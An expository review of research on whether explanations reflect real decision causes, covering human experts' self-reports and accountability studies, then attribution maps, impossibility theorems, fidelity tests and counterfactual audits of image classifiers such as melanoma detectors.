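Accountability is psychologists' term for the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, varied when it began. People read how real test-takers had answered 16 questions from a personality test and predicted their answers to 16 more. Those who learned before reading that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Those who learned only after reading did no better than people whose answers were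 anonymous. Accountability seems to have helped by changing how people took in the evidence, so it came too late for those who had already read it.

The same attentiveness can do harm when some of the evidence is worthless. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked students to predict the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. With only this information, participants who expected an interview about their judgements predicted averages 0.62 points away from the norm of 3.0, and those who did not expect one were 0.58 away. Other participants also read irrelevant facts, such as that the student played tennis and was cheerful. Their predictions were closer to the norm, 0.11 points away if they expected an interview and 0.32 if they did not. One participant who expected an interview took the fact that the student had never dated anyone for more than two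 months as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades.

Accountable people made better use of the extra facts when those facts were relevant. They gave weight to more of the evidence but didn't get better at choosing which parts deserved it. That helps an expert who has overlooked good local evidence and hurts one who was right to ignore the details. However, there was no real student whose grades could show who was right, and some participants may have reasonably assumed that the experimenters mentioned tennis for a reason.

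It also matters who will hear the reasons. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps when it begins before the decision, when people respect the audience but don't know its views, and when they are not under pressure to defend what they have already said or done. But experts often know what their audience wants. A court may expect a forensic examiner to point to particular features, and an examiner who knows this has a motive to look for features that will satisfy the court.

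Research on working professionals supports this caution. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising staff, found that accountability can lead people to stress what is socially acceptable to those they answer to rather than the most accurate information. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest* (INFORMS, 2000) describes a study in which auditors and salespeople tended to distort new evidence in favour of whichever option was ahead. Accountability reduced the distortion slightly among the salespeople but not among the auditors. Neither group was judging images. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) adds that most earlier studies used stable tasks in which chance played little part. This limits their relevance to forecasters more than to radiologists, since what tumours look like changes little from year to year.

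Asking experts to decide first and explain afterwards is only a partial safeguard, because an expert who must explain every case can prepare reasons in advance. The results of Hoffmann and colleagues suggest asking about a few randomly chosen cases after the expert has committed to an answer. Participants in their study knew they would be asked to explain but not when, and their accuracy did not measurably change. But they were still learning an artificial task, so an experienced radiologist might respond differently.

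## Whether the features experts name are the ones they used

An expert who explains a decision only after committing to it may be as accurate as one who never explains, but the explanation can still be false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they name a plausible cause, much as a bystander would. If this is true of radiologists, the spot a radiologist circles may be only the kind of feature radiologists believe they use, rather than the one that led to the decision.

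### Plausible causes and remembered ones

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it. Unlike knit or sheerness, position is not a plausible reason for liking a stocking.

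In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on a job applicant and rated her intelligence, her flexibility, how sympathetic she would be to clients and how much they liked her. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how much each fact had affected each rating, and outsiders who had not seen the file guessed these effects from one-line summaries. The readers' reports correlated .94 with the actual effects for intelligence, but between −.31 and .14 for the other three ratings. The outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports on all four ratings and closely matched them (correlations of .77 to .99).

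Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on shared beliefs about what influences people, which happened to be right about intelligence. They propose counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The experiment is a weak test of whether reports meet that standard, though. Each correlation covers only five facts, and the figures are averages over many people, so a reader who correctly reported an unusual reaction would have made little difference to them. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong.

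Ericsson and Simon replied that people can report what they attended to, provided someone asks soon afterwards about a particular occasion. They point out that participants couldn't have answered many of the questions in these experiments from memory. A shopper who saw the stockings in one order has no memory of choosing from a different order, so can only guess whether the order mattered. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know what they are attending to and often know the intermediate results of their thinking, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would expect a radiologist to report correctly that they had noticed a spot, but would be less confident in a report of how much the spot had influenced the decision.

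People's reports of their thoughts can be unreliable even when given promptly. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students solve anagrams, choose between gambles, complete visual patterns and add numbers in their heads. When students recalled their thoughts immediately after each problem, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks. Russo and colleagues compared these recollections with what students said while thinking aloud, an imperfect standard because thinking aloud changed accuracy in two of the tasks. Still, experts who write down their reasons after a decision are also recalling their thoughts, usually after a longer delay.

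### Not knowing, not having the words, and not saying

An expert's stated reason can differ from the real one because the expert doesn't know the real one, knows it but can't put it into words, or prefers to give a reason that sounds better. The people choosing stockings didn't know their real reason, so rewording the question would not have helped.

It is harder to show that people lack the words for what they know. Ericsson and Simon describe experiments from 1932 in which Smoke taught people to recognise categories of figures. Between 20% and 25% of the successful learners' descriptions were defective, usually because they were too broad. Yet learners who couldn't describe a category could almost always draw two correct examples of it. They evidently knew more than they had said, although, as Ericsson and Simon note, drawing two examples doesn't require a complete rule. The mammography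 specialists are a professional example, since they could name nine further features once they saw the images in order.

Pressing people to explain a judgment they can't put into words can produce a false reason. In a study by Rommetveit and Kvale, patterns signalled whether a player would win on a wheel of fortune. One boy had learned to predict the result correctly but, when asked, said he didn't know how the winning and losing patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals. This is one anecdote about a child, but a form that requires a location puts similar pressure on a radiologist who can say only that the whole breast looks wrong.

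An expert may also know the real reason for a decision but give a more acceptable one, as a forensic examiner might in court. Instructions can unintentionally encourage this. Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, asked people to assess damage to buildings in satellite images and to provide "convincing explanations" that justified their assessments. A participant could follow that instruction by marking the most persuasive damage, whether or not it had affected the assessment. Researchers could detect this by having the same experts explain similar cases to different audiences. If the experts' reasons changed with the audience but their decisions didn't, at least some of the reasons would be incomplete or false.

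### Working out the weights from the decisions

Policy capturing is the usual way to measure the fidelity of human explanations. Researchers collect an expert's judgements of many cases, record the features of each case, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements. They then compare these weights with the ones the expert claims to use.

Suppose a radiologist rates lesions from 0 to 100 for how suspicious they look. The lesions differ in whether their edges are irregular and whether the patient's breasts are asymmetrical. The average ratings, which are invented, are as follows.

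| Edge of the lesion | Breasts asymmetrical? | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | No | 20 |
| Irregular | No | 30 |
| Smooth | Yes | 60 |
| Irregular | Yes | 70 |

These ratings fit the equation

rating = 20 + 10E + 40A

where E is 1 for an irregular edge and A is 1 for asymmetry, and each is otherwise 0. The edge has a fifth of the combined weight. If the radiologist claims to give the edge 70% of the weight and asymmetry 30%, the claim is badly wrong, although it names two features that both had an effect.

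The method works only if the researchers have recorded the features the experts used. Suppose they recorded the edge but not the asymmetry, and 80% of the lesions with irregular edges were in asymmetrical pairs of breasts, compared with 20% of those with smooth edges. The average rating would be 30 + 0.8 × 40, or 62, for irregular edges and 20 + 0.2 × 40, or 28, for smooth ones. The regression would give the edge a weight of 34 points instead of 10, and a radiologist who claimed to judge by the edge would seem to be telling the truth. So a study that records only local features can't show that an expert relies on a global one, and may make a false local explanation look faithful.

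A simple weighted sum also fails when features matter mainly in combination. If the four ratings were 20 with neither feature, 25 with only the edge, 30 with only asymmetry and 80 with both, the edge would add 5 points without asymmetry and 50 with it. A regression without a term for the combination would give the edge a weight of 27.5, the average, which is wrong in both cases. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors and found that both used the factors in combination to a substantial degree. A broker who says that two factors counted only because they occurred together may be giving an accurate explanation that a list of separate weights can't express.

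Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that a study of this kind has to recover both the policy behind an expert's decisions and the policy the expert has in mind. If the two don't match, the expert may lack insight, but the researchers may also have fitted the decisions badly or asked for the weights awkwardly.

### What professionals know about their own weights

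In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the studies that had compared stated with fitted weights, mostly for clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. According to Nisbett and Wilson, every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training. A clinician learns that a high score on a schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, and could have said so before seeing any of the study's patients. They recommend also asking experts what weights an average colleague uses, because a report that describes a colleague's decisions equally well is not evidence of self-knowledge.

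The stockbroker studies are weak evidence about the profession. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman presented a quantitative method for describing how analysts use information. They asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method because its sample and cases were limited.

Research on family doctors has gone further in explaining the mismatch. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, fitted a separate policy to each doctor's prescribing decisions and judgements of heart-disease risk. The doctors tended to overrate certain cues. Harries rejected two explanations: that the doctors had insight but couldn't state it, and that the mismatch came from fitting a weighted sum to decisions made in some other way. The policies they stated were more like the pattern of information they selected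 than the pattern they used. We would expect this if people remember what they attended to and assume it affected their decisions. A doctor who always checks a patient's weight might sincerely call it important even if it rarely changes the prescription.

People may find it easier to recognise their own policy than to state it. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty found that many students could pick out the policy fitted to their own judgements from a set that included other people's. This suggests that some of the apparent lack of insight comes from having to describe how they judge as a list of numbers.

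Harries, Evans and Dennis gave 32 British family doctors a similar test in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, asking them to pick out their own policies from among those of other doctors. The doctors recognised the policies they had stated no better than the ones the researchers had fitted to their prescribing. If they had firmly believed in a mistaken account of themselves, they should have found the stated policies easier to recognise. Perhaps they had no settled account and gave weights only because the researchers asked for them.

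### Accurate reports about listed attributes

The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Only about 40% of them had added up all the attributes, which earlier researchers had usually assumed everyone does. The rest took shortcuts, such as using a single attribute. Morris and colleagues therefore used each person's choices to infer their method as well as their weights.

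The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82.

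Morris and colleagues also applied a standard similar to Nisbett and Wilson's. They showed each chooser's decisions to an observer, who earned more money for describing the chooser's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the choosers'. The choosers therefore knew something about their decisions that the observers could not work out from the choices or from general beliefs about what people want. The choosers were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

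People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. Hegdé and Bart's experts were similarly poor judges of their own explanations.

Accurate reports of this kind may not require a uniquely human form of introspection. *Worth the Weight* had 436 people and several language models choose between homes and then report how much weight they had given each feature. ChatGPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's, but those of ChatGPT 5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate.

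These results are good evidence that people can know how they choose when the attributes are on a list. The nine attributes of a home are already separate and named, so a person who attends to one has something definite to remember. A radiologist's task is different because nobody divides a mammogram into attributes in advance. A faint difference in texture across the breast may influence a radiologist who never attends to it separately, and Ericsson and Simon's theory then gives no reason to expect an accurate report. Morris and colleagues themselves mention early visual processing as something people can't report.

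The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they made their choices, and they reported their weights over 100 choices rather than their reason for a single choice. A radiologist could know that asymmetry usually matters to them and still be wrong about what made them suspicious of a particular patient.

### Marks on fingerprints and photographs

Researchers studying visual decisions often ask people to mark the image. Fingerprint examiners do this as part of their work. They mark minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, on a print from a crime scene, and then compare that print with a clear one from a known person.

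Ulery and colleagues (2015) recorded the marks that 170 examiners made before and during this comparison. Examiners had added or removed minutiae on the crime-scene print in about 90% of the cases where they decided that two prints came from the same finger. In the one false identification, the examiner had added almost all of the matching minutiae during the comparison.

The final set of marks is therefore a poor record of what the examiner saw in the crime-scene print alone. It is less clear whether the added details led to the decision. A clear print can show an examiner where to look for a real detail in a smudged one, and finding that detail can be a good reason to declare a match. But an examiner who already thinks the prints match may also look for details that support this, or see details that aren't there. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know when the examiner made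 each mark and when they reached a conclusion. Researchers could also give several examiners the same crime-scene print with different comparison prints. If the added details varied to suit the comparison print, some of them would have come from the comparison.

The regions people mark can sometimes reveal that their decision depended on the object as a whole. In *Minimalistic Explanations*, Schuessler and Weiß (2019) asked four volunteers to name everyday objects in photographs and mark the regions that mattered most. When in doubt, the volunteers were to choose regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. One person mistook a bottle opener for a key and drew several circles that together covered almost all of it, because the arrangement of its parts had made it look like a key. Others drew overlapping or connected circles and gave similar reasons. Schuessler and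 Weiß conclude that a set of separate regions can't express this kind of explanation.

This was a small pilot study, but it is a useful example because the volunteers were not limited to one small circle. If they had been, the person who saw a key would have had to circle one part of the bottle opener, and the study would have recorded a local reason for a judgement about the whole object.

People may leave out the surroundings even when they are free to mark them. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked 50 segments of a photograph by their relevance to classifying it. They ranked the segments containing the main object highest and neglected the scene around it. Other people then saw the segments one at a time, in order of rank. They needed fewer segments to classify the picture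 when the ranking came from a neural network, which had included more of the scene. This shows that the surroundings contained useful information, but not that the people who ranked the segments had used it. Müller and colleagues do suspect, though, that the rankings differed from what those people relied on.

### What gaze can add

Eye tracking doesn't require people to know or say which features they used. In a study by Rong and colleagues that Müller and colleagues also describe, people classified close-up pictures of birds from two very similar species. Their gaze was concentrated on the feature that distinguished the species. The regions that explanation methods highlighted for a neural network were less concentrated on that feature. When a network later had to classify the birds from parts of the pictures, it needed a smaller area if the parts were chosen using human gaze.

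Gaze has its own biases as a measure of which features people use. People tend to look at the centre of a picture, and bright or unusual things attract their eyes even when they are irrelevant. In Harries's study, the information doctors selected was a poor guide to the information they used. A radiologist may look at a lymph node for a long time to rule it out. Facial examiners were more accurate on average than students, although both groups distributed their gaze over the face in much the same way.

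If a radiologist looks at a spot and then circles it, the gaze record is evidence that they inspected it, but it can't show whether the spot changed their mind or they were already suspicious because of the rest of the image. Gaze is even less informative about global features, such as a difference in texture between two breasts, because there is no one place to look for them.

Changing the image provides better evidence about causes. For example, Evans and colleagues briefly showed radiologists small squares of breast tissue, and the lesion had a large effect while the tissue around it had a small one. But this result is an average over many radiologists and images, so it can't establish why one radiologist called one patient's mammogram abnormal. Testing a single decision by deleting parts of the image is practical only on models.

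### Reasons that are true but incomplete

Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a report of someone's thinking is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it omits. This is probably the best description of many local explanations. An expert who names an irregular edge has usually seen one, and it may well have influenced the decision, but the explanation can still leave out most of what the decision depended on.

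An experiment by Wilson in the 1970s, which Ericsson and Simon also describe, nearly measured such an omission. People learning a category wrote down their rule and sorted a set of test items. A week later they sorted the items again from their written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. The learners' second sorts agreed more with the strangers' sorts than with their own first sorts. The learners had apparently first used something they did not write down, and lost it within a week. The omission was small, however, since all the sorts agreed closely. Ericsson and Simon add that the test items may have reminded the learners of earlier examples, in which case the written rules lacked memories of those examples rather than a better rule.

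Experts in visual tasks could omit much more. The invented radiologist above gives a rating of 70 to a lesion with an irregular edge in asymmetrical breasts. If the radiologist explains this by saying "The edge is irregular", that is true, and the edge did affect the rating, but it accounts for only 10 of the 50 points that separate this case from one with neither sign. A colleague who took the edge as the whole explanation would expect a similar lesion with a smooth edge to be rated 20, but the radiologist would rate it 60.

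No study has measured how large this gap is for practising radiologists. The evidence from listed attributes suggests that they could report some global features quite accurately if the form had a place for them, as the mammography checklist did for asymmetry. If they can detect a texture but have never learned to name it, they may only be able to say that the whole image looks abnormal. That answer is vague, but it can reflect what they used more faithfully than a circle around the nearest spot would.

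## Whether local-feature explanations of models are faithful

It should be easier to test whether a decision depended on the spots an explanation highlights for a model than for a radiologist, because an engineer can delete part of an image and rerun the model thousands of times in an afternoon. Researchers still disagree about whether models' explanations are faithful, partly because the usual kind, an attribution map, gives each part of the image its own number, while a decision can depend on how the parts relate to each other.

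### How to make an attribution map

The simplest maps highlight the pixels with the steepest gradients, meaning those where a slight increase in brightness would change the model's output the most. This can fail when the model is already certain. If the output for "tumour" is 99.9%, a tiny change to any pixel makes almost no difference, so the gradient can be close to zero even on the tumour.

Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, avoids this by starting from an uninformative image, called the baseline, and turning it gradually into the real one. The attribution of pixel j is

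(x_j − b_j) × (average slope for pixel j on the way from b to x)

where x_j is the pixel's value in the real image and b_j its value in the baseline, which is often all black.

Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the output falls. LIME is similar but covers many combinations of patches.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the image. The software starts from the baseline, adds the real parts one at a time, and records how much the output changes as each part arrives. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n parts,

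φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of parts that leaves out part i, |S| is the number of parts in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when the parts in S are real and the rest come from the baseline. With hundreds of parts there are far too many sets to try, so the common software for this, SHAP, works from a sample.

### A model that compares two halves

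Suppose each half of an image is either dark (0) or bright (1), and a model outputs 1 only when the halves differ. This is a crude version of comparing the left breast with the right.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one half of its input is bright and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is all zeros. For the input (1,0), with a bright left half and a dark right half, adding the left half raises the output from 0 to 1 in either order, and adding the right half never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore 1 and 0. For the input (1,1), adding the first half raises the output to 1, and adding the second returns it to 0. Each half comes first in one of the two orders, so both Shapley values are ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

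If missing halves instead take random values, with 0 and 1 equally likely, the average output is 0.5 when neither half is known and when only one is. The whole change therefore happens when the second half is added.

| Input | Output | Occlusion with zeros | Shapley values, zero baseline | Shapley values, random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |

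The answer depended on both halves every time, since changing either one would have reversed it. But with the zero baseline, one map gives all the credit to the left half and the other gives none to either half. The Shapley values correctly sum to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline, but they don't show that the model relied on whether the halves differ.

The choice of baseline also changes the map completely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, traces many of their known failures to unreported choices like this one.

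A quite different model can produce the same map, so someone who had only the map could not tell which model produced it. For example, a model could give half a point for a bright left half and half a point for a dark right half, without ever comparing the two. With the random baseline, its values for (1,0) are also 0.25 and 0.25. If the halves swap places, the first model still outputs 1, but this one outputs 0.

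Similar problems arise with trained networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained small networks on logic puzzles, including ones where the answer is "true" when exactly one input is true (with two inputs, this is the rule about the halves). They added inputs that had no effect on the answer, then checked whether 14 attribution methods scored the inputs that mattered above the ones that didn't. In their earlier work, every method they analysed had missed necessary information in some situation, and many scored irrelevant inputs above zero. In the newer tests, many methods did worse when the answer needed several inputs together than when any one of several would do. Schwenke and Atzmueller concentrated on networks that solved their puzzle perfectly, so poor training can't explain the failures. The puzzles are very different from mammograms, but the inputs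 that matter are known.

### What the theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of the problem for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

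Suppose a model with one feature predicts a 60% risk for a patient, and its average prediction over the baseline is 50%. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to be 10 percentage points. This attribution does not show whether the risk would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly, because it compares the patient with the baseline average rather than with nearly identical patients.

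The same holds with more features. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two ways a model might behave close to the example, such as rising or falling with a feature, there are two models, one behaving each way, that get the same attribution, because their behaviour farther away can offset the difference nearby. Any rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the attribution alone will therefore, in the worst case, have a hit rate no higher than its false-alarm rate, which is a d′ of at most 0 in the terms used for human observers.

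The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the example and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine any behaviour near the example with linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks normally meet these conditions, but linear models don't, and attribution methods work for them. For very small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer by definition.

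It is also a worst-case result. The map alone can't guarantee an answer, but the models people actually train might be better behaved than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the attributions could reveal which way a feature pushed the output, or whether it affected the output at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, which no radiologist would offer as reasons, so the image result is less damaging than it sounds.

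Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. If the output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, and the question is whether it moves by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ, then n random tries will detect this with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries raise that to 92%. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000 tries for a similar guarantee. The method is practical for a few suspicious features, such as the pixels of a watermark, but not for every combination of regions in an X-ray.

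*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studied a different limit, which is how well any set of single-feature scores can predict the effect of deleting features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all ten features are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one or more features then lowers the output by 1. To predict this, each score would have to be 1, but all ten would also have to add up to 1. One of the best compromises gives each feature a score of 0.2. That predicts a drop of 0.2 for deleting one feature and 2 for deleting all ten, when the true drop is 1 in both cases.

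You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for up to 20 features and conjecture that it grows exponentially. For ten features the total is 251, spread over 1,023 possible deletions. Much of the growth comes from the number of deletions, which doubles with each extra feature. The average error per deletion falls from about 0.25 with ten features to about 0.18 with 20. But the error for deleting a single feature, which is probably what a reader of the map wants to know, rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

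The difficulty disappears if groups of features can have their own scores. You and colleagues prove that the error for any polynomial can be brought to zero with no more groups than the polynomial has terms. For the two bright halves, three scores are enough: 1 for the left half, 1 for the right half and −2 for the pair. They add up to the correct output, and the −2 records that the halves cancel each other out. So the error bound applies to explanations that score each part separately, but an explanation that can also score parts together can express a relation between them.

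More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring patches of breast tissue often do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Lean, a computer proof checker, has verified the proof. Equally accurate models can rely on different features from a correlated set, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't stay the same across all of them. A ranking can still be faithful to one particular model, but a hospital that retrains its model may get a different list of reasons with no loss of accuracy, and both lists may be correct.

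### Tests of fidelity

The most common fidelity test deletes the parts of an image that a map scores highest and records how fast the model's output falls. A fast fall counts as high fidelity. The reverse test, insertion, starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring parts first. Researchers still rely on such scores. *PhaseWin* (2026) presents a faster way to search for the regions that support a model's answer and evaluates the results mainly by insertion.

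Tests that delete part of an input have to fill the gap with something, and the choice of filler affects the result. Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that an explanation method scores better if it uses the same filler internally. A photograph with a grey square in it is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may fall just because the picture is strange. Engineers can avoid this by retraining the model on damaged pictures, but then they are testing a different model. Schwenke and Atzmueller add that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the answer.

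Deletion also handles redundant or relational evidence poorly. If a mammogram contains two obvious cancers, deleting one may change nothing, even though the model had detected both. In the example of the two bright halves, deleting one half raises the output from 0 to 1 and deleting the other brings it back to 0, so it is hard to say which half mattered more. The deletion score also favours models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is, as You and colleagues note.

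In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that replaces a model's trained weights with random numbers and makes the saliency map again. If the map looks much the same, it can't depend much on what the model learned. Some methods fail, including guided backpropagation, which modifies the usual rules for calculating gradients. Passing the test is less informative than failing it. Shapley values normally pass because they depend entirely on the model's outputs, but they still leave out the relation between the two halves.

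The third test plants a known cause in the training data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the training data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was equally common for cats and dogs.

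The maps barely reflected this. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, even when the watermark had been useless in training or absent from it. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all, produced pictures similar to the maps.

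Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that bright pixels had low numbers and dark pixels high ones. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but for three of the five methods, the watermark now mostly lowered the area's importance instead of raising it. The formula for integrated gradients suggests why, since it multiplies by a pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, a pixel with value 0 gets no importance, however much the model uses it.

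The same researchers also planted a global cue, in one of the few recent tests on a diffuse feature. They darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures in a set of 30,000. Networks trained on these relied heavily on overall brightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with the category. The maps covered three colour channels, including lightness, so they could show this cue. In four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on the test picture's brightness, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance on both darkened and brightened pictures, but only when the network had learned to use it.

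These results are strong evidence that a bright patch on a map doesn't prove the model learned to use that patch, but weaker evidence that the patch had no effect on the decision. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared (an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs and a faithful map should give it some importance. Clark and colleagues also used only one type of network and the default settings of each method. A planted watermark is easier to see than a faint texture, which may make maps look either better or worse than they would with the texture.

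### When maps work, and what else can show a global cause

Maps can be faithful when a few separate places each contribute to the answer. If a model adds up a score for each patch, the list of scores shows exactly how it reached its total. Maps can also be useful for other models when it is enough to know which regions the model used.

In 2022, Colin and colleagues tested whether maps highlighting parts of a picture help people predict a model's answers, in an experiment with 1,150 people. One of their models told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants saw examples of the model's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers to new pictures without any maps. In the last of three rounds, people who had learned from one kind of map predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Maps also helped somewhat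 with a model that classified leaves, but they didn't help people understand a model's mistakes on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The mapping methods' scores on standard tests of fidelity did not predict which methods would help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that the maps likely failed because they show people where to look but not what the model found there. For example, a highlighted leaf edge could mean that its curve, teeth or colour mattered.

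Groups of features can express more than single features. Weiqiu You and colleagues built a system that selects up to 20 groups of patches, each covering a fifth of the image, scores each group with an existing network and adds up the scores. Cosmologists used it on a network that estimates properties of the universe from maps of its matter. Large empty regions accounted for 51% of the estimate of average matter density, and dense clusters for 34%. The group scores add up exactly to the system's output, so they are faithful in that respect, but an ordinary network produces each score, and the system doesn't explain how. The system also made more mistakes than the existing network did on its own.

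Another approach is to score concepts that people can name, such as "striped" or "blurry", which need not be tied to one place in a picture. These scores can also mislead. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), Schrouff, Baur and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, whose colour was irrelevant to the answer. The network made no errors on the test pictures, but a well-known concept method found colour significant in two of its three layers, apparently because the network still recorded colour although the task did not require it. Schrouff and colleagues fixed this in their example by measuring how much of the change in output came through each concept.

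*Hide and Seek* (2026) removes a whole concept from consideration and measures the effect on the model. On two sets of photographs and three models, its scores matched the true ranking of the concepts better than the rival methods' scores did. The main weakness of concept methods is that someone has to think of the concept first, so a texture that no radiologist has named will be left out.

### What skin-lesion classifiers use

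To make a counterfactual image, a program alters a picture until the classifier changes its answer. People then look at what is different, so nobody has to guess the concept in advance. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough medical example. It audited five programs, including two smartphone apps, that judge whether a skin lesion is a melanoma.

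For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. They designed the training so that a generator would change only features that moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these pairs without knowing which image the classifier had labeled malignant. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and listed every difference they could see.

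The most frequent difference for all five classifiers was how dark the lesion was. Dermatologists use this sign too, and the darker version was nearly always the malignant one. Some classifiers also responded to the number of colours and to an atypical pigment network, which is on dermatologists' checklists. But many of the differences were outside the lesion, and the classifiers responded to hair, brown spots and grooves in the surrounding skin, sometimes in opposite directions. One app misclassified a harmless lesion as a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

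Several classifiers' outputs also changed with how pink the picture was. For one of them, the dermatologists noticed a difference in pinkness in 42% of the pairs. The tint often covered the whole picture, as a change of lighting would, so nobody could have circled it. DeGrave and colleagues expect that attribution maps would have missed most of what they found, because maps work best for causes in one place, whereas colours and pigment patterns overlap or spread across the picture. That seems right for the pink tint but is less obvious for a single patch of brown spots. The audit did not measure how often maps would have failed.

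The tint was also the one feature that DeGrave and colleagues could easily change by itself. They shifted the colour of 20,260 pictures and ran all five classifiers again. The outputs moved in the directions that the pairs had suggested. Making the pictures pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign, by as much as 0.17 on average, and another's towards malignant. This is much better evidence than a plausible explanation because it directly tests whether tint affects the output.

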